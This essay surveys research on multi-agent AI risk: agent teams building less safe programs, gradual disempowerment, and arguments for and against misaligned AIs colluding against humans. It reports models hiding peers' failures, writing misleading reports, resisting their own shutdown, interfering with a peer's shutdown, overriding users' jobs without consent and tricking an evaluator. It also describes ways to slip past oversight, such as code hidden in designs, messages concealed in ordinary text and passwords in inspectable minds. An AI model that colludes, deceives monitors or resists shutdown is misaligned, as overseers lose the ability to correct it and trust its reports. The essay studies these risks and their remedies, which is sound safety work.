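In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents running on the same model. The teams' programs were less safe. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

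The second task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to choose between accuracy and views. Teams again did worse than single agents, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a developer could not have predicted how a model would behave in a team from how it behaved on its own, or even from how a team of the same model did on another task.

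To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams tended to do these things less often than single agents. Many agents stuck to their own part of the job, and some that saw a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Averaged over the models, the gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, or by about 84%, once the analysis accounted for whether agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, the gap shrank by only 16%, which could be due to chance. Even the 84% reduction doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which runs included testing.

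The researchers also tried several remedies. This table shows how many percentage points some of them added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the models, with the single agent for comparison.

| | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
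| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's files. In the safety document, the manager stated what safety required, which seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, and at least on the sepsis task, it worked less well than making one agent responsible.

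All the agents in a team had the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and have to share something. Across 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, they compared groups in which each user had their own agent against a single coordinator that served everyone.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight allowance of computation that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. With the smaller Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. As groups grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6-sol. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other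 users' jobs without their consent, about four to seven times per run. This was unfair to those users, but runs where it happened usually got more valuable work done than other runs of the same scenario.

In another setting, a clinic was fully booked, and an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's routine appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate agents using Opus 5 succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the coordinator. In 80% of the cases the separate agents missed, at least one of them had learned by the end of the run all the facts that made the case urgent, so a lack of information was not the main problem. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, this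 raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Dividing work among many agents therefore need not make the result worse.

Software that blocked a purchase until the agent had read its messages also helped when several people's assistants placed a group order or booked a trip together. One user's special request nearly always reached the agent that completed the purchase, but often too late for that agent to read it. With the block in place, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 45% when those runs were repeated without it.

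These small, simulated harms show that agents can produce a result that none of them was aiming for, though not that AIs would disempower humanity. The remedies needed someone with authority over the whole group, who could appoint a lead or change the rules. Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups of agents that form on their own may have nobody in that position. In an economy full of AIs, the government is the obvious candidate, but gradual disempowerment would weaken people's control over it too.

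### Would people notice in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) objects that a slow loss of control would give people time to respond. Even if wages disappeared, humans would still own companies and land, and AIs could invest on their behalf. If AIs began to earn large incomes, governments could tax them. The leaders of the few countries and companies at the forefront of AI would not want to lose power, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. If their AIs were truthful, those AIs would give them expert warnings of the danger. The essay therefore guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is one-tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

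Ordinary people might also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the theory of gradual disempowerment for treating society as passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike for rules about AI. Jedlička expects AI to provoke similar conflicts, which could slow it down or change its course.

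But noticing the problem may not be enough. Christiano expects that many people would sense something was wrong even as they got richer, and that countries that slowed down would fall behind. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps people in charge and grows by 10% a year, while the other leaves decisions to AIs and grows by 20%. After 25 years, the first country's economy would be almost eleven times its original size but would produce only a tenth of the two countries' combined output. The growth rates are invented, but the example shows how a country can prosper and still lose most of its relative power.

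Reversing course would also become harder with time. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined that people had handed their work to 100 billion AI employees. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would then be an AI that did not want to undo the change, and together the AIs could stop people from undoing it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

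The objection is convincing if AIs are truthful and humans own them. Even then, this arrangement mainly protects owners and rulers, and everyone else could still lose their influence. The objection is weaker if AIs are slightly misaligned, because leaders could no longer count on honest warnings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this might happen with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down risks, so companies sell more of those. People who insist on truthful AIs use AI less and start fewer companies, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

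### No one to switch off

People could try to bargain with a single rogue AI, threaten it or cut off its power, but these methods work less well when the harm comes from many AIs at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that has no single agent behind it and no single event that marks it. In the world of click-maximisers, a deal with one AI would not bind the others, and if people shut one down, its rivals would take over its resources. The Lag-Attack-Defense model helps little here because it is about which AI attacks first, and these AIs may never attack one another.

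Correction is easier when no AI is trying to prevent it. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had no reason to obstruct the safety lead, whereas a scheming AI might have looked for ways around the lead or tried to get the job itself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise argues that an AI that is misaligned but not seeking power would not stop people from improving their oversight of it. The resistance would come mainly from people and companies profiting from the existing arrangement. Click-maximisers are harder to correct because each has its own reason to avoid being shut down.

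The advantage would also disappear if some of the AIs began to seek power. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes AIs that want influence and behave well as long as being useful is the best way to get it. In his scenario, a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few automated systems fail, and the disruption spreads to others. Once people could no longer recover from such a failure, these AIs would have more to gain from securing influence in the aftermath than from continuing to obey. They could all turn on humans at about the same time without having agreed to, because the same crisis would change each one's incentives.

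## How AIs with different goals could agree to act against humans

AIs that had agreed on a plan could turn on humans together without waiting for a crisis. But AIs with different goals have no obvious reason to trust one another. If one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with staples, each is an obstacle to the other. Some people hope to take advantage of this by having each AI check the other's work and rewarding it for reporting anything suspicious.

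### Twenty superintelligences

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects this plan to fail once the AIs are clever enough. In an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he considers a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks its "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the 20 cooperate with each other but not with humans. If they would all do better by making a deal than by informing on one another, they have a strong reason to find a way to make one. The people who set them against each other would have to anticipate every way they could do so.

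In an example from Yudkowsky, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants staples, and another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can still commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain by deceiving the humans.

This is a prediction about what very capable AIs would usually do, not a proof, since one can imagine twenty superintelligences, one of which would rather help people. The prediction depends on whether each AI would gain enough from the plot to take the risk and could rely on its partners.

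### What a conspirator would gain

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the first condition. Suppose a group of AIs has an 80% chance of defeating humanity, and will divide the universe equally if it succeeds. Its members get nothing if they fail. An AI that stays loyal to humans gets something that it values at 0.1, on a scale where the whole universe is worth 1. An AI then does better by joining if

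0.8 × (value of its share) > 0.1.

The value of a share depends on the AI's goals. Suppose the whole universe is worth 1. An AI that values resources linearly gets twice the value from twice the resources, so a twentieth of the universe is worth 0.05 to it. Another AI might value each extra galaxy less than the last. If a share's value to it is the square root of the share, a twentieth is worth about 0.22. The table shows what each kind of AI would expect from joining.

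| Members of the group | Linear valuer | Square-root valuer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Both kinds of AI would join a group of two. The linear valuer would refuse to join a group of twenty, because it expects only 0.04 from the plot and gets 0.1 by staying loyal. The square-root valuer would join any group of up to 63. In reality, the chance of success would vary with the size of the group. Two AIs might have to defeat eighteen others as well as the humans, while a group of twenty would have no AI rivals but more members who could reveal the plot.

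The square-root valuer looks easier to recruit partly because the calculation fixes the value of loyalty at 0.1, which is equivalent to a tenth of the universe for the linear valuer but only a hundredth for the square-root valuer. Suppose humans promised each of the twenty AIs 4% of the universe and kept 20% for themselves. The linear valuer would expect 0.04 from either loyalty or the plot. The square-root valuer would prefer the promise, which it values at 0.2, to the plot, from which it expects 0.18. AIs that care less about extra resources may therefore stay loyal for a smaller share, provided they believe that humans will keep their word.

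### Reading each other's minds

The AIs would also have to trust each other to keep their agreement. Once humans were out of the way, the strongest AI could break its promise and take everything, and its partners would know this from the start. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs could deal with this problem by inspecting each other's minds to check whether they were honest. AIs too complicated to check might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy.

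Since 2004, game theorists have studied an idealised version of this, a prisoner's dilemma played by computer programs that read each other's code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself and reports it otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both use this program get 3 each. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program will report it, so neither has a reason to switch. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this arrangement is highly fragile. If someone adds a meaningless comment to one program's code, the two programs no longer match and they report each other.

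*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical, and that never stay silent when the other program reports. They do this by looking for mathematical proofs about each other. One such program, DupocBot, stays silent only if it can prove that its opponent will stay silent too.

Two DupocBots will both stay silent if their search for a proof is long enough, even though each seems to need the other to go first. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a particular statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs stay silent. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and stay silent, so the statement would be true. That much can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem there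 is a proof that both stay silent.

Real AIs would rarely have full information about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) extends the theory to programs with only partial information about their opponents. For example, an AI might be able to ask another questions without seeing its code, or might know only that they come from the same company. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when successful strategies could spread through a population. Cooperation in these games represents collusion, so the results suggest that developers should control how much AIs can learn about one another.

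In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano doubts that AIs will cooperate by reasoning about each other's code any time soon. He argues that early powerful AIs will be too messy for this and will have to learn about each other much as humans would, by watching behaviour and using the same kinds of tools. This is a good reason not to apply the mathematics of DupocBot to current AIs, whose weights nobody can read like a program. It gives less reason to be confident that superintelligences won't cooperate this way, because they might understand such systems much better or replace them with something easier to verify.

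### Building a successor together

Two AIs that could not trust each other might still trust a third AI that they had built together. Thane Ruthenis describes this possibility in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (AGIs are AIs with the full range of human mental abilities). Each AI would write down its goals precisely, and the group would design a successor that pursued a weighted combination of them and give it all their resources. For instance, an AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples could build an AI that wanted both equally, and neither would have to worry about what the other did afterwards.

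In one version of Yudkowsky's story about the designer and the checker, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. Human reviewers miss the code, but the checker sees that the new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, so it approves the design.

The method requires the AIs to solve the alignment problem for themselves. An AI that could not reliably give a successor its own goals would risk being replaced by something that cared about neither paperclips nor staples. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences will find a solution, which is plausible, but the first AIs able to threaten humans might not have one yet. The AIs also could not openly build the successor while humans were supervising them, so they would have to cooperate against humans first. Even then, each would have a chance to sabotage the work in its own favour. Ruthenis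 replies that humans manage to negotiate treaties despite similar temptations.

If humanity joined twenty AIs in the arrangement as an equal partner, each AI's share would fall only slightly, from 5% to about 4.8%. But *If Anyone Builds It* argues that humans could neither propose a trustworthy design for the successor nor tell whether the AIs' design served human interests. The AIs could therefore offer humans a place in the agreement and give them nothing.

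### Reasoning alike

AIs might even cooperate without contacting each other, if each could infer the other's decision from its own. This idea comes from logical decision theory, a family of theories about how to choose when one's choice is logically connected to what others do. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out the main version.

A puzzle called Newcomb's problem shows how this theory differs from more familiar ones. A player may take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses, so causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends taking both boxes.

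But players who follow this advice usually end up poorer if the predictor is good. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, players who take only the second box average *p* × $1,000,000, while players who take both average (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box therefore pays better on average whenever *p* is above 50.05%.

A player who follows functional decision theory takes one box. The player treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. A predictor that has modelled the player well has in effect computed the same function and got the same answer, just as two identical calculators show the same answer to 7 × 8 without affecting each other.

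The same reasoning resolves the prisoner's dilemma for two AIs that decide in the same way. One cannot report while the other stays silent, so they get 3 each if both stay silent or 1 each if both report, and both choose silence. An AI using evidential decision theory would also stay silent here, but because it treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar AI will choose.

Ruthenis argues that superintelligences with different goals might conspire against humans without any discussion. There are many ways to reason badly, he says, but good reasoners become more alike as they improve, so superintelligences could predict each other far better than humans could predict them. He compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interrogations. Humans would be like a third suspect, whom the two hardly know, who looks like the liar because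 his story is different.

An AI that cooperates in this way does so to further its own goals, not out of friendliness. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares points out that such an AI would betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on what the AI does. He then imagines a person who offers to release a paperclip-making AI from a locked box in exchange for half the universe. If the person can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, they would release either kind, and the treacherous one would end up with twice as many paperclips. The AI therefore has no reason to be honest. For the bargain to work, the person would need to understand the AI well enough to know what it would do long after its release. Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI that well could probably build an aligned one instead.

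The theory is controversial. *On Functional Decision Theory* is a public account by a referee who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, found serious problems with it and believes the theory is wrong. The journal rejected the paper. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that agents who reason in this way will not necessarily acquire more resources than others, so competition may not favour them. It also argues that very clever agents can still end up in conflict, because a strategy can be the best choice given what an agent knows and still lead to an outcome that is bad for everyone. For example, two AIs that think alike but have different information might each believe that the other is weaker and will back down, each demand 60% of the universe, and end up fighting.

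There is some evidence about how AIs actually reason, which matters whatever philosophers conclude. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, telling each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The small model GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. An older model, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random.

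When the models explained their reasoning, they mostly described cooperation as the best choice for themselves and seldom mentioned the good of both players. Some treated the similarity score as the probability, *s*, that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier, this can favour cooperation. If a player who doesn't match makes the opposite choice, silence is worth 3*s* and reporting is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so silence is better when *s* is above 71%. If a player who doesn't match always reports, silence is still worth 3*s* but reporting is worth only 1, so silence is better when *s* is above 33%.

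These results suggest that some current models would cooperate with AIs they believed to be similar. But Kundu and colleagues also found that two of the models responded to similarity scores that were only random noise, which makes perceived similarity a poor basis for trust. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, so cooperation between two AIs is not strong evidence that twenty would cooperate. But newer AIs may be more inclined to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to look more favourably on evidential decision theory.

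### Who gets to negotiate

Ruthenis thinks AIs could plausibly use proofs and decision theory to reach agreement, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this. Oligarchs who hate each other often cooperate to exploit the same population, and executives who compete for promotion unite against outsiders. He thinks this happens because the powerful can communicate with one another more easily and more often than with the weak. Each round of talks gives the participants another chance to protect their interests, and anyone absent gets a worse deal.

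He tells a story about a tribe whose land attracts colonisers from two rival industrial nations. The two sides hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe secretly offers one side his knowledge of the land and his help in trapping the other, in return for protection. The offer is good, and that side considers it seriously.

But before the tribesman's next meeting, the two nations meet several times to discuss territory, trade and other disputes. The nation with the offer hints at it to win a small argument. Its rival becomes suspicious, which makes a trap harder to set and the offer less valuable. After a few more exchanges, the rival has guessed the whole plan and makes a better counteroffer. The two nations then divide the land between them, and the tribe loses without either nation having to be loyal to the other.

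Ruthenis believes superintelligences would have an even greater advantage over humans. They might hide messages in the wording of ordinary text, where human supervisors would not notice them. A superintelligence might care little about a small reward from humans if cooperation with another AI could bring it a star system.

This argument is easier to accept than one that depends on AIs proving theorems about each other, but it assumes that AIs talk to one another more than they talk to humans. Agents within one company can do so. OpenAI's agents exchanged millions of messages while working on the Navier–Stokes equations. AIs from rival companies may have far less contact. Their owners can read or block the messages between them and can talk to their own AI as often as they like, whereas the tribe could not listen in on the colonisers' meetings or decide when they took place.

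### Is it a fight over everything?

Two AIs that each want the whole universe might seem to have no reason to help each other, because their game looks zero-sum, with any gain for one being a loss for the other.

AIs that are at risk of being shut down can both gain by cooperating against humans. Suppose each of two AIs values ruling the universe at 1, and gets 0 if the other rules it or if humans shut both down. If they overthrow humans and toss a coin for the universe, each expects 0.5, so both prefer this to a shutdown. The game would be zero-sum only if each AI disliked the other's victory as much as it wanted its own. Losing would then be worth −1, and the coin toss would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as a shutdown. AIs with unrelated goals are unlikely to be so opposed. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would object to another AI making staples only because they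 use metal that could have become paperclips.

Developers could try to train AIs with exactly opposite goals, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants as few as possible. This would take more control over AIs' goals than developers have now, and developers with that much control could give the AIs good goals instead.

The objection is more persuasive if one AI will almost certainly end up ruling everything. The AIs would then have less reason to share the universe, and a partnership between them could last only until one could overpower the other. One AI might just as well join humans to defeat its rival. But even a short-lived partnership could disempower humanity, and a fight between the AIs afterwards would come too late to help humans.

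### AIs that side with humans

Some AIs might prefer humans as partners. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay expects AIs that are partly aligned with humanity to form a natural coalition, because they share some of its aims. The fully misaligned AIs would form a rival coalition, held together only by convenience, and would have trouble trusting each other. The commenter compares the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

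This could happen if there are enough partly aligned AIs, but Ruthenis's argument assumes that developers have failed to align any of them properly. Such a failure might still leave some AIs partly aligned, depending on how closely their faults are correlated. An AI that cared nothing for people might also side with them in exchange for a share of resources, particularly while humans controlled the power stations and chip factories. In the calculation about twenty AIs, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept anything above 4% of the universe. Humans could offer that much if one informer were enough to stop the plot.

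If several AIs accused one another of plotting and each asked for a reward, humans might not be able to tell an honest warning from an attempt to get rid of a rival. An honest AI would then have less reason to warn them.

### Tools that work both ways

Anything that helps AIs trust each other may also help humans check them. If an AI could prove to its partners that it would keep a promise to divide the universe, its developers might be able to read the same proof and discover the plot. If AIs recruited one another by email, a human investigator could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. A developer can also examine its own model's weights, which a rival company's AI normally cannot see, so at least at first, humans may have better access to an AI's mind than its potential partners do.

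Superior intelligence could reverse this advantage. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can inspect but not understand. Another superintelligence can read the password, and the AI cooperates only with those who know it. How well the tools work for each side therefore depends on how far humans, helped by AIs they can trust, lag behind the conspirators in understanding such minds.

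Christiano separately objects that humans may not need to rely on what AIs want. Developers could train many AIs to find flaws in each other's proposals, and keep the AIs that found the most convincing flaws. Training would then favour AIs that compete, even if they would all have gained by colluding. He thinks Yudkowsky's case needs both the claim that AIs would want to cooperate and the claim that training could not produce useful competition anyway. The objection is strongest when humans can judge whether a flaw is real. An AI that cleverly concealed a shared plot might look as competitive in training as one that would expose it.

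### Protecting another AI without being asked

AI agents have already helped each other against their overseers' wishes, apparently without making a deal. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. All of them were OpenAI's and may have had the same goal from the start, so the incident is weak evidence about AIs with different goals.

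*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested more directly whether a model would protect another AI. The researchers gave the model an ordinary office task, such as grading the other AI's work or tidying a server. Doing the task properly would lead to the other AI being shut down or deleted. Nobody told the model to protect the other AI, and the model's only information about their past work together came from files or a stored memory.

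The eight models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and three Chinese models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. All of them protected the peer in at least some runs, by writing misleading reports, interfering with the shutdown, pretending to obey or trying to save a copy of the peer. The researchers also varied how cooperative the peer had been, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The models protected even uncooperative peers, but they protected cooperative ones more, at rates of up to 99%, though rates that high were not typical. The models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

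*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, supports the main finding but not always the size of the effect. Its results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup, possibly because Google had altered the model. More reasoning made Gemini more protective but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. In 99% of Kimi K2.5's misbehaving runs, the model noticed that it was going against its instructions and gave a reason. The Claude models sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, which at least lets a supervisor know about the disagreement.

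*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the original researchers suggested the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The replication favours the first explanation. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who had the same history with the model and would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, even though being fired is milder than being deleted.

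Neither explanation requires a bargain. The peer had promised nothing, and the model stood to gain no share of a prize, so the calculation about joining a plot would not account for this kind of cooperation. A model that is reluctant to harm others could be an unreliable monitor, because it might hide another AI's failures to prevent that AI from being shut down. But if its reluctance extends to humans, it would also be less likely to join a plot against them.

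## What makes agreements between AIs fail or last

A group of AIs that agreed to deceive humans would still have to keep the agreement. If one member took a better offer or confided in the wrong AI, the others could lose everything. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences to cooperate against humans and thinks they would overcome such problems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can readily prevent even superintelligent AIs from colluding, and can therefore safely use AIs they do not trust.

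### Six conditions

Drexler listed five conditions that help collusion, and the opposite of each hinders it. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a sixth, communication.

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few AIs | Many AIs |
| Effect of one defector | The plot survives | The plot fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
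| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | Few, limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that all can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden |
| Shared knowledge | All know how things stand | Each knows only part |

Numbers matter because every extra member has to accept the plan, keep it secret and receive a share of the gains.

The effect of one defector depends on how people use the AIs. Suppose twenty AIs inspect a dangerous design, and each has an independent 80% chance of joining a plot to approve it. If a majority vote decides, the plot needs eleven members and has a 99.7% chance of getting them. If a single objection can stop the design, the plot needs all twenty, and its chance falls to about 1%.

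Similar AIs can predict one another and are more likely to have the same goals. If AIs have opposed goals, one may gain by exposing another.

Communication lets AIs propose a plan and settle who gets what. Companies need it too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives an example from container shipping, where the European Commission found that companies were using public announcements to signal future price rises to each other. The Commission did not fine them, but made them stop publishing prices they had not committed to.

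Repetition gives an AI something to lose by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each AI does better by reporting if they play only once. But suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and each AI stays silent until the other reports it, then reports in every later round. With the same payoffs, staying silent earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Reporting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Silence is at least as good whenever *p* is 50% or more.

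This works only if each AI can see what the other did. Idowu and colleagues mention that competition authorities often recommend sealed bids for this reason. In an open auction, cartel members can see when one of them cheats and respond at once. With sealed bids, a member can undercut the others and win the contract before they find out.

Two AIs that are both willing to collude may still fail to do so if neither knows the other is willing. An AI that suggests a plot to a stranger may be talking to an honest AI.

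Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that hinder collusion. Several different AIs would propose answers, because competition improves quality. Others would look for mistakes, and any one could expose a deception. Each AI would get only the information its task requires. Developers would use fixed models that don't remember earlier tasks, so each decision would in effect be separate from the others.

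Useful agents often need to remember earlier work and exchange many messages, as OpenAI's agents did while working on the Navier–Stokes equations. Idowu and colleagues add that restricting communication can hinder legitimate cooperation, and that agents might still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions.

Superintelligences might also infer each other's existence and collude without exchanging messages. Drexler replies that AIs capable of this would also infer that some of the others were specialised critics with opposing roles, and would conclude that deception was risky or impossible. His argument depends on how diverse the AIs are. If all the critics were copies of the AI they criticised, a superintelligence could infer that too, and would have less reason to think deception was risky.

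### Price-fixing between AI sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these conditions in a simulated market. Language models acted as sellers and set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. They could not send messages, but in most versions they could see one another's past prices. Two sellers competing normally would charge $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. Two "patient" agents, which were instructed to value future profits, settled at $1.80 on average after about 195 rounds. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned avoiding a price war.

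| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent, one simple trial-and-error algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
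| Five patient agents | 3% |

Groups of five sellers hardly colluded, as Drexler would predict, but groups of three charged more than pairs did. Differences between sellers reduced collusion when they affected a seller's goal or what it could see. An agent that aimed only for immediate profit had no reason to keep its price high. An agent that could not see its rival's prices did not respond when the rival tried to get both to raise prices, and the rival then began to undercut it.

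When the two models differed in size, they took longer to collude, but the price was barely lower. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Both came from the same family, so a developer probably can't get independent critics by using a large and a small version of one model.

Matching visible prices is much easier than maintaining a secret plot. The sellers had nothing to hide, and nobody offered them a reward for reporting their rivals.

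### How secrets leak

Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 5% chance of informing on it. If the members decide independently, a conspiracy of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of staying secret, and a conspiracy of 100 has about a 0.6% chance. But if the members are all copies that decide alike, either all inform or none does, so the chance of secrecy is 95% however many there are.

The next table adds two cases. In the first, the conspiracy consists of sets of five copies, and each set decides independently. In the second, each member decides independently, but humans act only after two members inform, perhaps because they worry about false accusations.

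| Members | All independent | Sets of five copies | All copies | Two informers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | 81% | 95% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36% | 95% | 4% |

If a plot involves a hundred AIs in sets of five copies, and the copies in each set make the same choice, it is no more likely to leak than a plot among twenty independent AIs. If overseers wait for a second informer before acting, a plot among twenty AIs is twice as likely to survive.

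The chance of keeping a secret also falls over time. If the 5% applies to each year, twenty independent members have a 13% chance of keeping it for two years, while copies have a 90% chance.

The results depend heavily on the 5% chance that each member informs. If that chance were only 0.1%, a hundred independent members would keep their secret about 90% of the time. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the chance would be close to zero for very clever AIs, because informing would leave them worse off. Drexler's conditions are ways to raise it and to keep the members' decisions independent.

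### Two AIs or many

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the AI safety researcher davidad finds Drexler's arguments convincing but thinks that preventing collusion takes careful design and a large ensemble of AIs. Davidad agrees with Yudkowsky that the chance of collusion between only two unconstrained AIs probably approaches 1 as they become superintelligent.

This matters for a proposed safety method called debate, in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. The judge relies on each debater to expose the other's errors, so an agreement between them removes the safeguard. A pair is also the easiest conspiracy to hold together, because each AI has only one partner to understand and persuade, and the two divide all the gains between them. If each had a 5% chance of informing on the other, they would keep their secret about 90% of the time.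 Kundu and colleagues also found that language models cooperate much less readily with more than two players, which supports the same conclusion.

Using many AIs is not enough by itself to prevent collusion, since a hundred copies that decide alike keep a secret better than two independent AIs. Davidad therefore also favours giving AIs work in which collusion would achieve little. For example, an AI could suggest where a program should look for a proof, while the program checked every step. Bad suggestions would slow the search but could not make the program accept a false proof.

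### Paying informers

People can also make conspirators more likely to inform by rewarding them for it. The US government promises not to prosecute the first company that confesses to a cartel, and the European Union has a similar policy. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, escaped its entire fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that depended partly on how early they had cooperated. Such policies create a race to confess, because each member knows that another may confess first. Some authorities also pay individual informers a share of the fines.

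Idowu and colleagues suggest ways to apply these policies to AIs. The first agent to leave a collusive arrangement and hand over its records could escape punishment, while later ones would get less leniency. A platform could pay a bounty to any agent that reported suspicious behaviour by another. It could also run agents that only looked for collusion and did not compete for anything else.

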